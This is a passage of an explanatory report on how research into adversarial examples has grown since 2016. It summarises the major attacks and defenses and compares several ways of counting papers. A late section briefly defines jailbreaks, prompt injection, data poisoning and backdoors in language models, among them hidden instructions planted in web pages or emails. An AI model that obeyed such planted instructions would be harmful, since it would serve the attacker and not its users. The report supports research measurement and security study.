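# The growth of adversarial example research since 2016, measured in papers and citations

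## What adversarial example papers are about, and where the field stood in 2016

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a trained machine learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers study how to construct such inputs, how to protect models against them, and why they exist. This was a small specialty in the mid-2010s, but by September 2025 the best-known public list of papers on it had more than 13,000 entries.

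The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that an image classifier labeled correctly and altered the pixels too faintly for a person to notice. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The classifier then labeled the altered pictures "ostrich", including two that Toner and Acharya (2022) describe in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* as a school bus and a fluffy white dog.

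Random noise is far less effective at causing errors than changes designed to cause them. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with designed changes that had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Designed changes also transfer, meaning that an example built against one network often works on another with a different design or different training data.

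In symbols, let f be the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and d the change. The attacker wants a d for which

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is a budget and ‖d‖ is the size of the change in some chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. All three stand in for "a person would not notice", and Carlini and Wagner concede that none measures human perception perfectly. A targeted attack asks for more than an error: it asks for one particular wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round, with no fixed budget, and looked for the smallest d that produces a label of their choice.

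Researchers disagree about how small the change must be. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, since a real attacker who can change more will do so to get a more confident error. Carlini and Wagner don't count sounds as adversarial examples if a phone takes them for a voice command but a person hears only noise, because such sounds don't resemble any original. Anyone who counts papers therefore has to choose how broadly to define an adversarial example.

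### Attacks, defenses and adversarial training

An attack is a procedure for finding d. Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. These attacks adjust the picture while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights.

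The version that takes the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in one step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The method is based on the paper's explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn. The change per pixel stays tiny while its effect grows with n, and a color picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

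*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to a picture that flips its label. It treats the network as linear around the current picture, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. In one comparison, its changes were about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for missing the label the attacker wants, and it searches for the weight that gives the smallest successful change. It is slow and thorough, taking up to 10,000 gradient steps for each weight it tries.

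Projected gradient descent repeats the fast gradient sign step many times at a small step size, and after each step moves the image back within the allowed distance from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, which made the method the obvious benchmark for new defenses. The method already existed before the paper made it famous.

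A defense is meant to prevent, detect, limit or rule out these failures. Some defenses reject suspicious inputs, some come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label, and others retrain the model. Defensive distillation, the best-known defense of 2016, trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's softened output probabilities instead of the original labels. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But a failed attack proves little. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that this bound is useless if the attack is weak. A lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

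An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defense is final, and that if the defense changes, the attacker can respond with a new attack. Defensive distillation was an early case. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, dated July 19, 2016) reported that it held against the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that it worked by inflating the numbers that enter the network's last layer, which makes a standard attack fail. They scaled the numbers back down, made two other minor changes, and got the network to give the label they wanted on 96.4% of digit images. The two results are compatible because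 they came from different attacks on the same defense. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) described adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for testing a defense.

Adversarial training is the defense in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during its own training. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version, but each example cost too much computation for wide use. The fast gradient sign method removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and attacked digits equal weight in training and saw the error rate on attacked digits fall from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the idea as a single problem:

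minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so training against a stronger attack should produce a stronger model. Models trained against projected gradient descent kept 89% accuracy under attack on digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

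### From spam filters to printed photographs

Biggio and Roli argue, with some justification, that security researchers had already been working on the problem for a decade by 2014, the year many papers give as the field's start. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. Researchers hoped at the time that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Only 0.025% of the files evaded it, which they attributed to its nonlinearity.

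They had used an attack suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first published at a European conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear model, under a distance budget much like the ε above. They altered a handwritten "3" so that it was classified as a "7", and they attacked PDF malware detectors under the realistic restriction that an attacker can add content to a file but not safely remove it. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks looked more secure at first because their gradient was almost flat in places, which stalled the search. Adding a term that pulled the file toward known harmless ones restarted it. Distillation would also look secure in 2016 because the search for adversarial examples stalled.

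Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to understand what a network had learned, and expected that getting the network to mistake one object for another would take visible changes to the object's shape or background. It took almost no visible change. This surprising result, shown on pictures anyone could look at, drew in computer vision and deep learning researchers and gave the field the name "adversarial examples". Security researchers often kept the older term "evasion attack", which Carlini (2018) treats as a synonym in a reading list for newcomers.

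Up to this point, most attackers had access to the model or a good set of training data for it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) needed neither for the black-box attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, in which the attacker sees only the labels that a remote model returns. They used the remote model to label a small set of inputs and trained a substitute model on the results. They then generated new inputs in the directions where the substitute's output changed most, had those labeled too, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they created adversarial examples against the substitute and relied on them to transfer to the remote model. A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), posted in May, extended the transfer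 result from neural networks to other kinds of machine learning model.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (July 2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photos to a standard classifier. Its top guess was right for 79.8% of the ordinary pictures and 36.4% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method, which changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Attacks that made subtler changes worked less well in photographs. One cut accuracy to 1% on the original image files but only to 60% on the photographs. In the same year, Sharif and colleagues used conspicuous patterns instead, printing eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for somebody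 else. A 2026 survey, *Face De-Identification*, treats those frames as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition.

### Why 2016 is a sensible starting point

By the end of 2016, newcomers could find nearly everything they needed to write a paper on adversarial examples. The gradient attacks were public, including the "basic iterative method" of Kurakin and colleagues, which is essentially projected gradient descent. Newcomers could also extend existing black-box and physical demonstrations, and researchers had just shown publicly that a prominent defense failed. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), posted in October, showed that a single change can make a network mislabel most natural images. CleverHans, a free software library described that same month in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), reduced the fast gradient sign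 method to one function call.

The groups of papers that Toner and Acharya examined included almost nothing from before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015, and took off around 2017. A count that begins in 2016 therefore starts in the last year of slow growth, and almost any later figure will look large against such a low base. The count also leaves out the earlier work on spam and malware, though a search for "adversarial example" would miss most of that work anyway.

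### arXiv, preprints and conferences

Most of the papers in this report appeared first on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post preprints, which are manuscripts made public before peer review or without it. Moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper in a suitable category, but nobody referees it. Posting costs nothing and takes days, so arXiv has the fullest and earliest record of the field, including papers that no conference accepted.

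In machine learning and computer security, conference papers have the standing that journal articles have in most sciences, including with hiring committees. The leading conferences review full papers, reject most of them, and publish the rest as finished work. They usually take a few months to decide, while many journals take a year or more. That speed matters because a defense against adversarial examples can be broken within months of publication.

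| Area | Main conferences |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ICCV, ECCV |
| Computer security | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS, NDSS |

ArXiv and conference records give different dates for the same work. Papernot and colleagues posted their black-box attack in February 2016 and presented it at a security conference in April 2017, so a conference count puts it a year later than an arXiv count. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues went online in December 2013, but most authors cite it as 2014, the year of the conference. Sharif and colleagues submitted the eyeglass paper to a conference before Kurakin and colleagues posted theirs, but it became public later. The gap is widest for the PDF malware attack of Biggio and colleagues, which they published in 2013 but put on arXiv only in August 2017. A count by posting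 date therefore includes it in the boom, although it was published before the boom began.

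## How the papers are counted

ArXiv sorts papers into categories such as machine learning, computer vision, and cryptography and security, but it has no category for adversarial examples, so people have to go through the papers themselves or use software to count them. Published totals range from under 6,000 to nearly 50,000, mostly because people differ in what they count and how.

### Carlini's list and its continuations

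The best-known total comes from "A Complete List of All Adversarial Example Papers", a web page that Nicholas Carlini kept for years. Carlini is the security researcher who co-wrote the 2016 attacks on defensive distillation. The list includes only arXiv papers that are mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. Carlini called it "unfiltered", meaning that it includes papers regardless of quality. By late 2019 it had more than 1,000 entries.

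Lorenz borrowed the idea for a similar list, described in *Adversarial Examples (Related Work)*. Software adds new arXiv papers, and a bag-of-words classifier, which considers a text's words but not their order, gives each paper a probability of being about adversarial examples. About twice a week, Lorenz reads the new entries and deletes the unrelated ones. Carlini's list also combined a classifier with hand review. The newest entries on such a list always include some mistakes, so the count for the latest month can fall after a review.

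The reviewer can delete wrong entries by hand, but never sees the papers that the software missed. Lorenz admits that he can't guarantee he has captured every paper, and that some of his judgment calls may be inconsistent.

Carlini's list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. At least two groups have built on it. The Trustworthy-AI-Group added Carlini's entries up to September 1, 2023 to its own list and asks readers to report missing papers, according to SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers*. A research group at Waseda trained a classifier on all 13,697 entries and runs it on new arXiv papers every week.

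Waseda's classifier works in two steps. It first turns each paper into a list of numbers, one per word, by a method called TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the number for a word is

(times the word occurs in the paper) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of papers in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. "Perturbation" gets a high value because few papers use it, and "the" gets almost none. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

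score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Waseda University lists every paper that scores at least 40%. On September 1, 2026, the list contained 2,806 papers submitted since September 15, 2025. A person reviewed Carlini's entries, while Waseda's depend on the score alone, so adding the two totals mixes two standards.

### How a very accurate classifier still makes many mistakes

Waseda reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998 on papers that the classifier did not see in training. This means that in 99.8% of random pairs of one paper that belongs on the list and one that doesn't, the classifier gives the higher score to the one that belongs. That is an excellent ranking result, but the number of wrong papers that end up on the list also depends on the score cutoff and on how rare the right papers are.

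A worked example makes the difference clear. Assume that 30,000 new papers reach arXiv in a month, that the classifier scores all of them, and that 200 are really about adversarial examples. Assume also that the scores in each group, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.998 then puts the centers of the two curves 4.07 standard deviations apart, and each choice of cutoff has a fixed price:

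| Share of true papers caught | Share of unrelated papers let in | True entries | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.1% | 198 | about 1,209 |
| 95% | 0.76% | 190 | about 228 |
| 90% | 0.26% | 180 | about 79 |
| 80% | 0.06% | 160 | about 19 |

At the 95% setting, the classifier rejects more than 99% of unrelated papers, but the false entries still outnumber the true ones because there are 149 unrelated papers for every relevant one. If Waseda harvests only some arXiv categories, the pool is smaller and the problem is milder.

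Waseda lists 226 papers for August 2026. Under the same assumptions, that total corresponds to a cutoff between the 90% and 80% rows. The list would then include about 50 papers that aren't about adversarial examples and miss about 25 that are.

The scores allow a rough check that doesn't require guessing the size of arXiv. If they are well calibrated, 60% of the papers with a score of 60% belong on the list, and the sum of all the scores is the expected number of correct entries. For August the sum is about 152, so about a third of the 226 entries would be wrong. Waseda does not promise that the scores are calibrated, and the sum leaves out any papers that belong on the list but scored below 40%. Still, both estimates suggest that a substantial minority of the entries are mistakes.

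Some likely mistakes are easy to spot from the papers' titles. A paper scoring 41% concerns an "adversarial" loss for generating better images. One at 46% measures Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors, and one at 40% is about a Lotto game, a game theory model in which opponents divide resources among several contests. Words like "adversarial", "attack" and "defense" seem to have raised these papers' scores.

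A stricter cutoff would remove these three, but it would also remove "Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions", which scored 41%. Randomized smoothing is a standard way to prove that small changes can't alter a model's output. The AUC obscures this difficulty because most arXiv papers are easy to reject. A paper on galaxies and a paper on backdoors count equally as unrelated, though the classifier is likely to misclassify only the second.

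### Keyword searches

A keyword search is much less work, and anyone with access to the same database can repeat it. Literature surveys often start from a database instead of arXiv. For example, *A survey on adversarial attacks in computer vision* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2022) mapped the subject using 5,923 articles from Scopus, a commercial database of journals and conference proceedings.

A search for "adversarial", the obvious term, also finds papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, two networks train against each other, with one making fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. The method has nothing to do with fooling a finished model, but it became very popular in the same years as adversarial examples, so a chart of the search results would show the rise of GANs as much as anything else.

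Narrowing the search to "adversarial example" creates the opposite problem, because it misses relevant papers. Waseda gives 21 papers from August 2026 a score of 96% or more. Only two of them have that phrase in the title, while 12 have "adversarial" or "adversarially". The rest use words such as "evade", "robust" or "backdoors". Searching abstracts would find more of them, but the results would still depend on the search terms. *New features*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls keyword searches "brittle" because the searcher may miss an important term and researchers change their vocabulary over time.

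### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Toner and Acharya, who were both at CSET, got around the vocabulary problem by using citations. Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, whatever terms they use. An algorithm had already grouped the papers in CSET's database into clusters on that basis, so the task was to find the right clusters. Their study covered three areas of AI safety, including robustness, and went as follows:

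1. They wrote a list of keywords. For robustness these included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", along with looser terms such as "error correction" and "fail-safe".
2. They kept the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. That left 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, mostly its most cited and most connected recent papers, and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction. That left 13.
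4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped those where less than 40% of papers were relevant. That left eight, three of them on robustness.

The largest robustness cluster had 4,406 papers and dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of a sample of its papers relevant. The other two clusters had 967 and 781 papers, with 82% and 79% of their samples relevant. Applying these percentages to the full clusters gives about 5,600 relevant papers out of 6,154.

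These checks make the count more trustworthy than a raw search, but the samples were only big enough for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so as many as 600 papers in the largest cluster could be irrelevant. Papers also counted as relevant if they were about robustness in general, which includes accidental failures. The 5% rule can't find a cluster whose papers use none of the keywords. Toner and Acharya reran some searches with Chinese translations of the terms and found no further clusters.

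The bigger drawback is that nobody can repeat the count on today's map. New papers add citations, which change the clusters. CSET's major update in August 2021, before the study came out, removed the original clusters, so Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the most similar new ones.

### Subject classifiers in large databases

ETO and OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work, use software to assign subjects to papers in bulk. This allows comparisons between adversarial machine learning and other subjects, but no one checks the individual papers.

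ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million articles, describes how ETO uses Wikipedia to score each article's relevance to a subject. A language model converts the Wikipedia articles on the subject into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same for each research article, and the similarity between the two embeddings is the article's relevance score. The scheme has 281 fields, with 102 subfields and 706 narrower topics in areas including AI and computer security. ETO says the method is reliable in the aggregate but sometimes gives odd results for single articles. ETO also merges duplicate records and keeps the earliest year. Merging helps when counting adversarial example research, where the same paper often appears as a preprint and again at a conference.

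ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the page on adversarial machine learning to the Almanac, ETO's public dashboard, in 2026. The update builds on an expanded classification of research fields that ETO had announced the year before, so the page probably uses the Wikipedia method, though ETO uses other models for some AI subjects. ETO says in its *Documentation* for the Almanac that it errs on the side of inclusion, usually counting an article toward a subject if that subject is among the article's three highest-scoring ones. As a result, its totals tend to be high.

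Human readers would also disagree about some papers. When ETO built a separate classifier for AI safety, in which it includes robustness, two people independently labeled 256 articles and agreed on 75% of them.

OpenAlex divides all research into 4,516 topics, starting from citation clusters that researchers at Leiden University helped build. The underlying data, described in Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications*, cover 71 million publications from 2000 to 2023 and 1.715 billion citation links between them. A language model gave each cluster a name and a description.

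In October 2026, OpenAlex replaced the classifier that assigns papers to topics. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, the old classifier tried to predict which citation cluster a paper belonged to, while the new one is a language model that reads the title, abstract and journal name and picks the topic that fits best. On a random test set, the new classifier's main topic matched the one chosen by two AI judges 81.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the old classifier. OpenAlex notes that this test favors the new system because the judges also relied on title and abstract. On arXiv papers, agreement with the authors' own category at the broader field level rose less, from 75% to 83%.

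Older OpenAlex topic totals are therefore not comparable with new ones. A page from PapersFlow, a company that sells research software, suggests how loose such a topic can be. The page, *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, lists 49,180 papers under a heading that matches an OpenAlex topic name, but none of its ten most cited works is about adversarial examples. They include MobileNetV2 and Xception, which are general-purpose image networks, and a 1976 book on the theory of evidence. Papers on adversarial examples routinely use and cite such networks, which may be why a citation-based system included them.

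OpenAlex's 2025 data also lacked topics for many papers. In February, Augustyn (2026) reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* that about 27% of documents had no topic. Another user replied that the problem began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when more than 80% of papers lacked one. A chart made at that time would have shown a sharp drop in papers on nearly every subject in late 2025. Even now, OpenAlex totals depend on the query. The standard count for a topic includes only papers with that main topic, while a search across all three assigned topics returns more.

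### Why the totals disagree

ETO's country figures imply a total of about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 8,984 articles with an author in China and puts them at 27% of the total. The percentages are rounded, but the figures for the United States and India narrow the range to between 32,800 and 33,500. The total may be higher, because ETO may exclude articles with no known country from these calculations.

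| Source | Papers | Period | What it counts | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's list | 13,697 | To September 2025 | Papers mainly about adversarial examples, or using them extensively | arXiv |
| Waseda University | 2,806 | September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026 | Papers that resemble those on Carlini's list | arXiv |
| Long and colleagues | 5,923 | To about 2022 | Adversarial attacks, mainly in computer vision | Scopus |
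| Toner and Acharya | 6,154 | To about 2021 | Three clusters on robustness | Journals, conferences and preprints, some in Chinese |
| ETO | About 33,000 | 2019–2024 | Adversarial machine learning | Journals, conferences and preprints, with an English title or abstract |

ETO's total covers only six years but is about 2.4 times Carlini's. Limiting Carlini's list to the same six years would widen the gap.

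ETO's count is higher partly because "adversarial machine learning" usually includes attacks on training data and attacks that extract private data from a model, and Carlini treats adversarial examples as one sub-field of it. ETO's database also includes journals and conferences whose authors may never post to arXiv, and Carlini's list misses any paper that isn't posted there. The generous three-subject rule, if ETO applies it here, would raise its total further.

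ETO's total leaves out a good deal of Chinese work because ETO has lost access to many Chinese sources and limits the Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract. In 2022 Toner and Acharya could still use China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database.

Carlini's total is the best guide to work on adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because a person applied the same rule for years. ETO's total is better for the wider subject, but its exact figure is less reliable.

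### Do attacks on language models count?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Like an adversarial example, it is an input designed to make a trained model fail. But the usual definition of an adversarial example starts with an original input x that has a correct label y, and limits how much x can be changed. Many jailbreaks have no original input, and there is no single correct answer to compare the output with. Most jailbreaks would not count as adversarial examples under the standard that Carlini and Wagner applied to noise that a phone recognizes as a command.

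Prompt injection is a closer fit. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack involves an original document, a change to it and a task the model should have carried out, but the change need not be small.

Data poisoning falls outside the definition because the attacker alters the training data, not the input. Backdoors are a mixed case because the attacker usually tampers with training so that a chosen trigger in a later input causes the error. Toner and Acharya's data partly separate these topics from adversarial examples. Poisoning and backdoors were prominent in a smaller cluster, but that cluster also contained work on adversarial examples. "Poisoning" has since also come to mean planting false documents in a collection that a language model consults, an attack closer to prompt injection.

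Reference works tend to define the field broadly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, discusses defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking alongside defenses against altered images. That breadth makes sense for a security guide, but it would distort a measure of growth since 2016, because work on a new kind of system would look like more work on the old problem.

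Waseda's August 2026 list shows how much depends on this choice. The table compares the 21 titles that scored 96% or more with the 21 that scored between 57% and 63%, sorted by title alone:

| Apparent subject | 96–100% | 57–63% |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs, evasion or robustness | 20 | 4 |
| Poisoning or backdoors | 1 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks, prompt injection and other misuse of language models, agents or generators | 0 | 10 |
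| Something else, or unclear | 0 | 3 |

Most of the high-scoring papers are on topics that were already familiar in 2018, such as traffic signs, malware detectors, object detection and adversarial training. Even those on newer systems, such as models that control robots, are about fooling a model with altered inputs. The subject changes at scores of around 60%, where typical papers are "When Prompts Control Robots", about prompt injection, and "Tripwire", about getting a model to refuse harmful requests.

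Moving the cutoff changes both the size of the field and its contents:

| Cutoff | Papers in August 2026 | Titles that name jailbreaks or prompt injection | Titles that name poisoning or backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 77 | 4 | 7 |
| 60% | 129 | 9 | 17 |
| 50% | 171 | 16 | 23 |
| 40% | 226 | 23 | 30 |

With Waseda's 40% cutoff, 52 of the 226 titles mention at least one of these disputed subjects. Many other papers concern language models or agents without using those words in their titles, so the true share is larger.

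Even a high cutoff is a poor substitute for a definition, because the score measures how closely a paper's wording resembles that of Carlini's entries. "Low-ASR Backdoors" scores 96%, though it is unclear whether backdoors belong. "Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training" scores 59%, even though adversarial training is the field's best-known defense. Deciding whether jailbreaks belong requires a written rule and a person to apply it, and Waseda's list has had neither since it replaced Carlini's.

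## Growth in the number of papers

Researchers posted a little over one paper on adversarial examples a day in 2019 and about eight a day in 2025–26. Most of that increase probably came in the first few years. The subject now seems to be growing more slowly than computer science as a whole.

### The takeoff around 2017

Toner and Acharya date the start of rapid growth to around 2017. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, used the updated version of the same citation map and gave the same date for the main cluster on adversarial attacks.

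*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) puts the start of the growth slightly earlier. It counts the attack and defense papers cited in SoK ("systematization of knowledge") papers, a kind of survey published by security conferences. Both kinds were rare through about 2015, and attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016. The date may be earlier because surveys tend to cite the first papers on a topic.

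Other areas of AI research also grew rapidly at about the same time. Toney and Probasco found rapid growth from around 2017 in explainable AI and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it covers. Some of the growth in adversarial example papers is therefore part of the general growth of AI research.

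Changes in vocabulary can also look like growth. Toney and Probasco checked titles and abstracts for words associated with trustworthy AI, such as "robustness" and "security". The share of papers in the adversarial attack cluster with at least one of these words rose from 25% to 57% as the cluster grew. Counting only papers with those words would have overstated the cluster's growth by a factor of about 2.3.

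### Totals since 2019

In a talk in August 2019, Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the total at over 1,000 papers, growing by more than one a day. Later totals come from several sources:

| Date | Papers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Over 1,000 | Carlini's talk |
| Mid-2021 | 4,406 | Toner and Acharya's main cluster |
| March 2025 | Just over 10,000 | *AutoAdvExBench* |
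| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list |
| September 2026 | 16,503 | Carlini's list plus Waseda's additions |

These points don't form a single series. Toner and Acharya's cluster includes journal and conference papers that never appeared on arXiv. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defenses. To find those defenses, it first ran a simple classifier over arXiv papers and kept about one in 60, which left just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.

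If that figure were an earlier count of Carlini's list, the list would have had to grow by about 3,700 papers in six months, or 20 a day. More likely, the papers it counts were collected well before March 2025 or filtered more strictly, so the calculations below leave the figure out.

### How fast the daily rate grew

Waseda University listed 2,806 papers over 351 days, or 8.0 a day. Carlini gave the rate as "more than one a day" in his 2019 talk, about six and a half years before the middle of Waseda's period. If the rate in 2019 was one a day, it doubled every 26 months, or grew by 37% a year. If it was two a day, it doubled every 39 months, or grew by 24% a year.

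The running total grew faster, from about 1,000 to 13,697 papers in six years, doubling every 19 months. It is a less informative measure, because it keeps rising even if researchers post the same number of papers every day. At a constant eight papers a day, the total would take 4.7 years to double again.

### Exponential, linear or flattening

Under exponential growth, the running total and the daily rate rise by the same percentage each year. If N₀ is the total at the start, then after t years

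N(t) = N₀ · e^(kt)

and the number of new papers per year is k · N(t). Setting the total at 1,000 in mid-August 2019 and 13,697 in mid-September 2025 gives k = 0.43. The formula then implies 1.2 new papers a day in August 2019, which matches Carlini's remark. But it also implies 16 a day by September 2025, twice what Waseda found.

The next table compares this curve with two slower ones. All three start at 1,000 papers in August 2019 and reach 13,697 in September 2025.

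| Growth from 2019 to 2025 | New papers it implies for Waseda's 351 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of papers every day | About 2,000 | 5.7 |
| Daily rate starts at one and rises steadily | About 3,900 | 11.2 |
| Exponential | About 7,000 | 20.0 |
| Waseda's actual count | 2,806 | 8.0 |

The actual count is far below the exponential curve and well below the steady rise. The simplest explanation is that the daily rate climbed steeply soon after 2019 and then flattened. Toner and Acharya's cluster fits this, since it had 4,406 papers by mid-2021, when the exponential curve gives about 2,400. The comparison is loose because the cluster is not limited to arXiv.

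The starting total is also approximate. Carlini still described his list as "1000+" papers in November 2019, and he may have added older papers later. But even with a starting total of 1,500, the exponential curve would give about 5,700 new papers for Waseda's period, twice the actual count.

A bigger worry is that the slowdown begins exactly where Waseda's classifier replaced Carlini's list. If growth had stayed exponential, the classifier would have to be missing about 4,000 papers, or 60% of the total. That is unlikely, given how well it did on papers it had not seen in training.

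Waseda's list may well overcount relevant papers. Judging by the scores for August 2026, only about two-thirds of that month's entries belong on the list. If the same was true all year, the list contains about 1,900 relevant papers, or 5.4 a day, and omits an unknown number of others. Carlini's list grew by an average of 5.7 a day between 2019 and 2025, so the daily rate may have stopped growing.

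Growth stopped earlier in one small part of the field, attacks against models that work with tables of data, such as network traffic records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 publications on these attacks. The number per year rose from 2018 to 2021 and then leveled off. This is weak evidence about the whole field because there are so few publications.

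The papers cited in SoK surveys are even less useful for recent years. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* points out that surveys always underrepresent recent work because they take time to write and publish.

### Monthly counts in 2026

Waseda groups its entries by month. The last column of the table includes only papers that scored at least 90%.

| Month in 2026 | Papers | Per day | Scored 90% or more |
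|---|---|---|---|
| January | 204 | 6.6 | 49 |
| February | 231 | 8.3 | 45 |
| March | 248 | 8.0 | 56 |
| April | 241 | 8.0 | 51 |
| May | 341 | 11.0 | 68 |
| June | 295 | 9.8 | 70 |
| July | 220 | 7.1 | 51 |
| August | 226 | 7.3 | 40 |

The number of papers rose 67% from January to May and fell 34% from May to August, but neither change reflects a trend. The NeurIPS submission deadline is usually in May, and many authors post their papers around the time they submit them. The number of high-scoring papers also jumped in May and June, so loose matches alone don't explain the peak.

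Paper counts elsewhere on arXiv also rise sharply within months. Computer science papers rose by 27% from April to May 2025, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*. The machine learning category had 1,593 entries in *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Jul 2019* and 2,237 in *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Oct 2019*, a rise of 40%.

The remaining 800 papers on Waseda's list date from September 15 to December 31, 2025, an average of 7.4 a day. The average for January to August 2026 was 8.3 a day. The increase may be seasonal, since only the second period includes the May peak. Waseda's first full month was October 2025, so the same month can't be compared across two years until the October 2026 count is available.

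### Compared with the rest of arXiv

ArXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions in all subjects by March 12, 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. By then Carlini's and Waseda's lists together had about 15,000 entries, or about one in every 200 submissions.

Computer science is a fairer comparison. *Article statistics for 2019* gives 3,219 new computer science papers for January 2019 and 3,314 for February. The counts for the same months of 2025 were 8,432 and 10,696, a combined 2.9 times as many, or growth of about 20% a year. Adversarial example papers grew faster overall, by 24% to 37% a year over a similar period.

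But they didn't do so throughout. The table shows adversarial example papers as a share of arXiv's computer science papers:

| Period | Share |
|---|---|
| 2019, at one paper a day | 0.9% |
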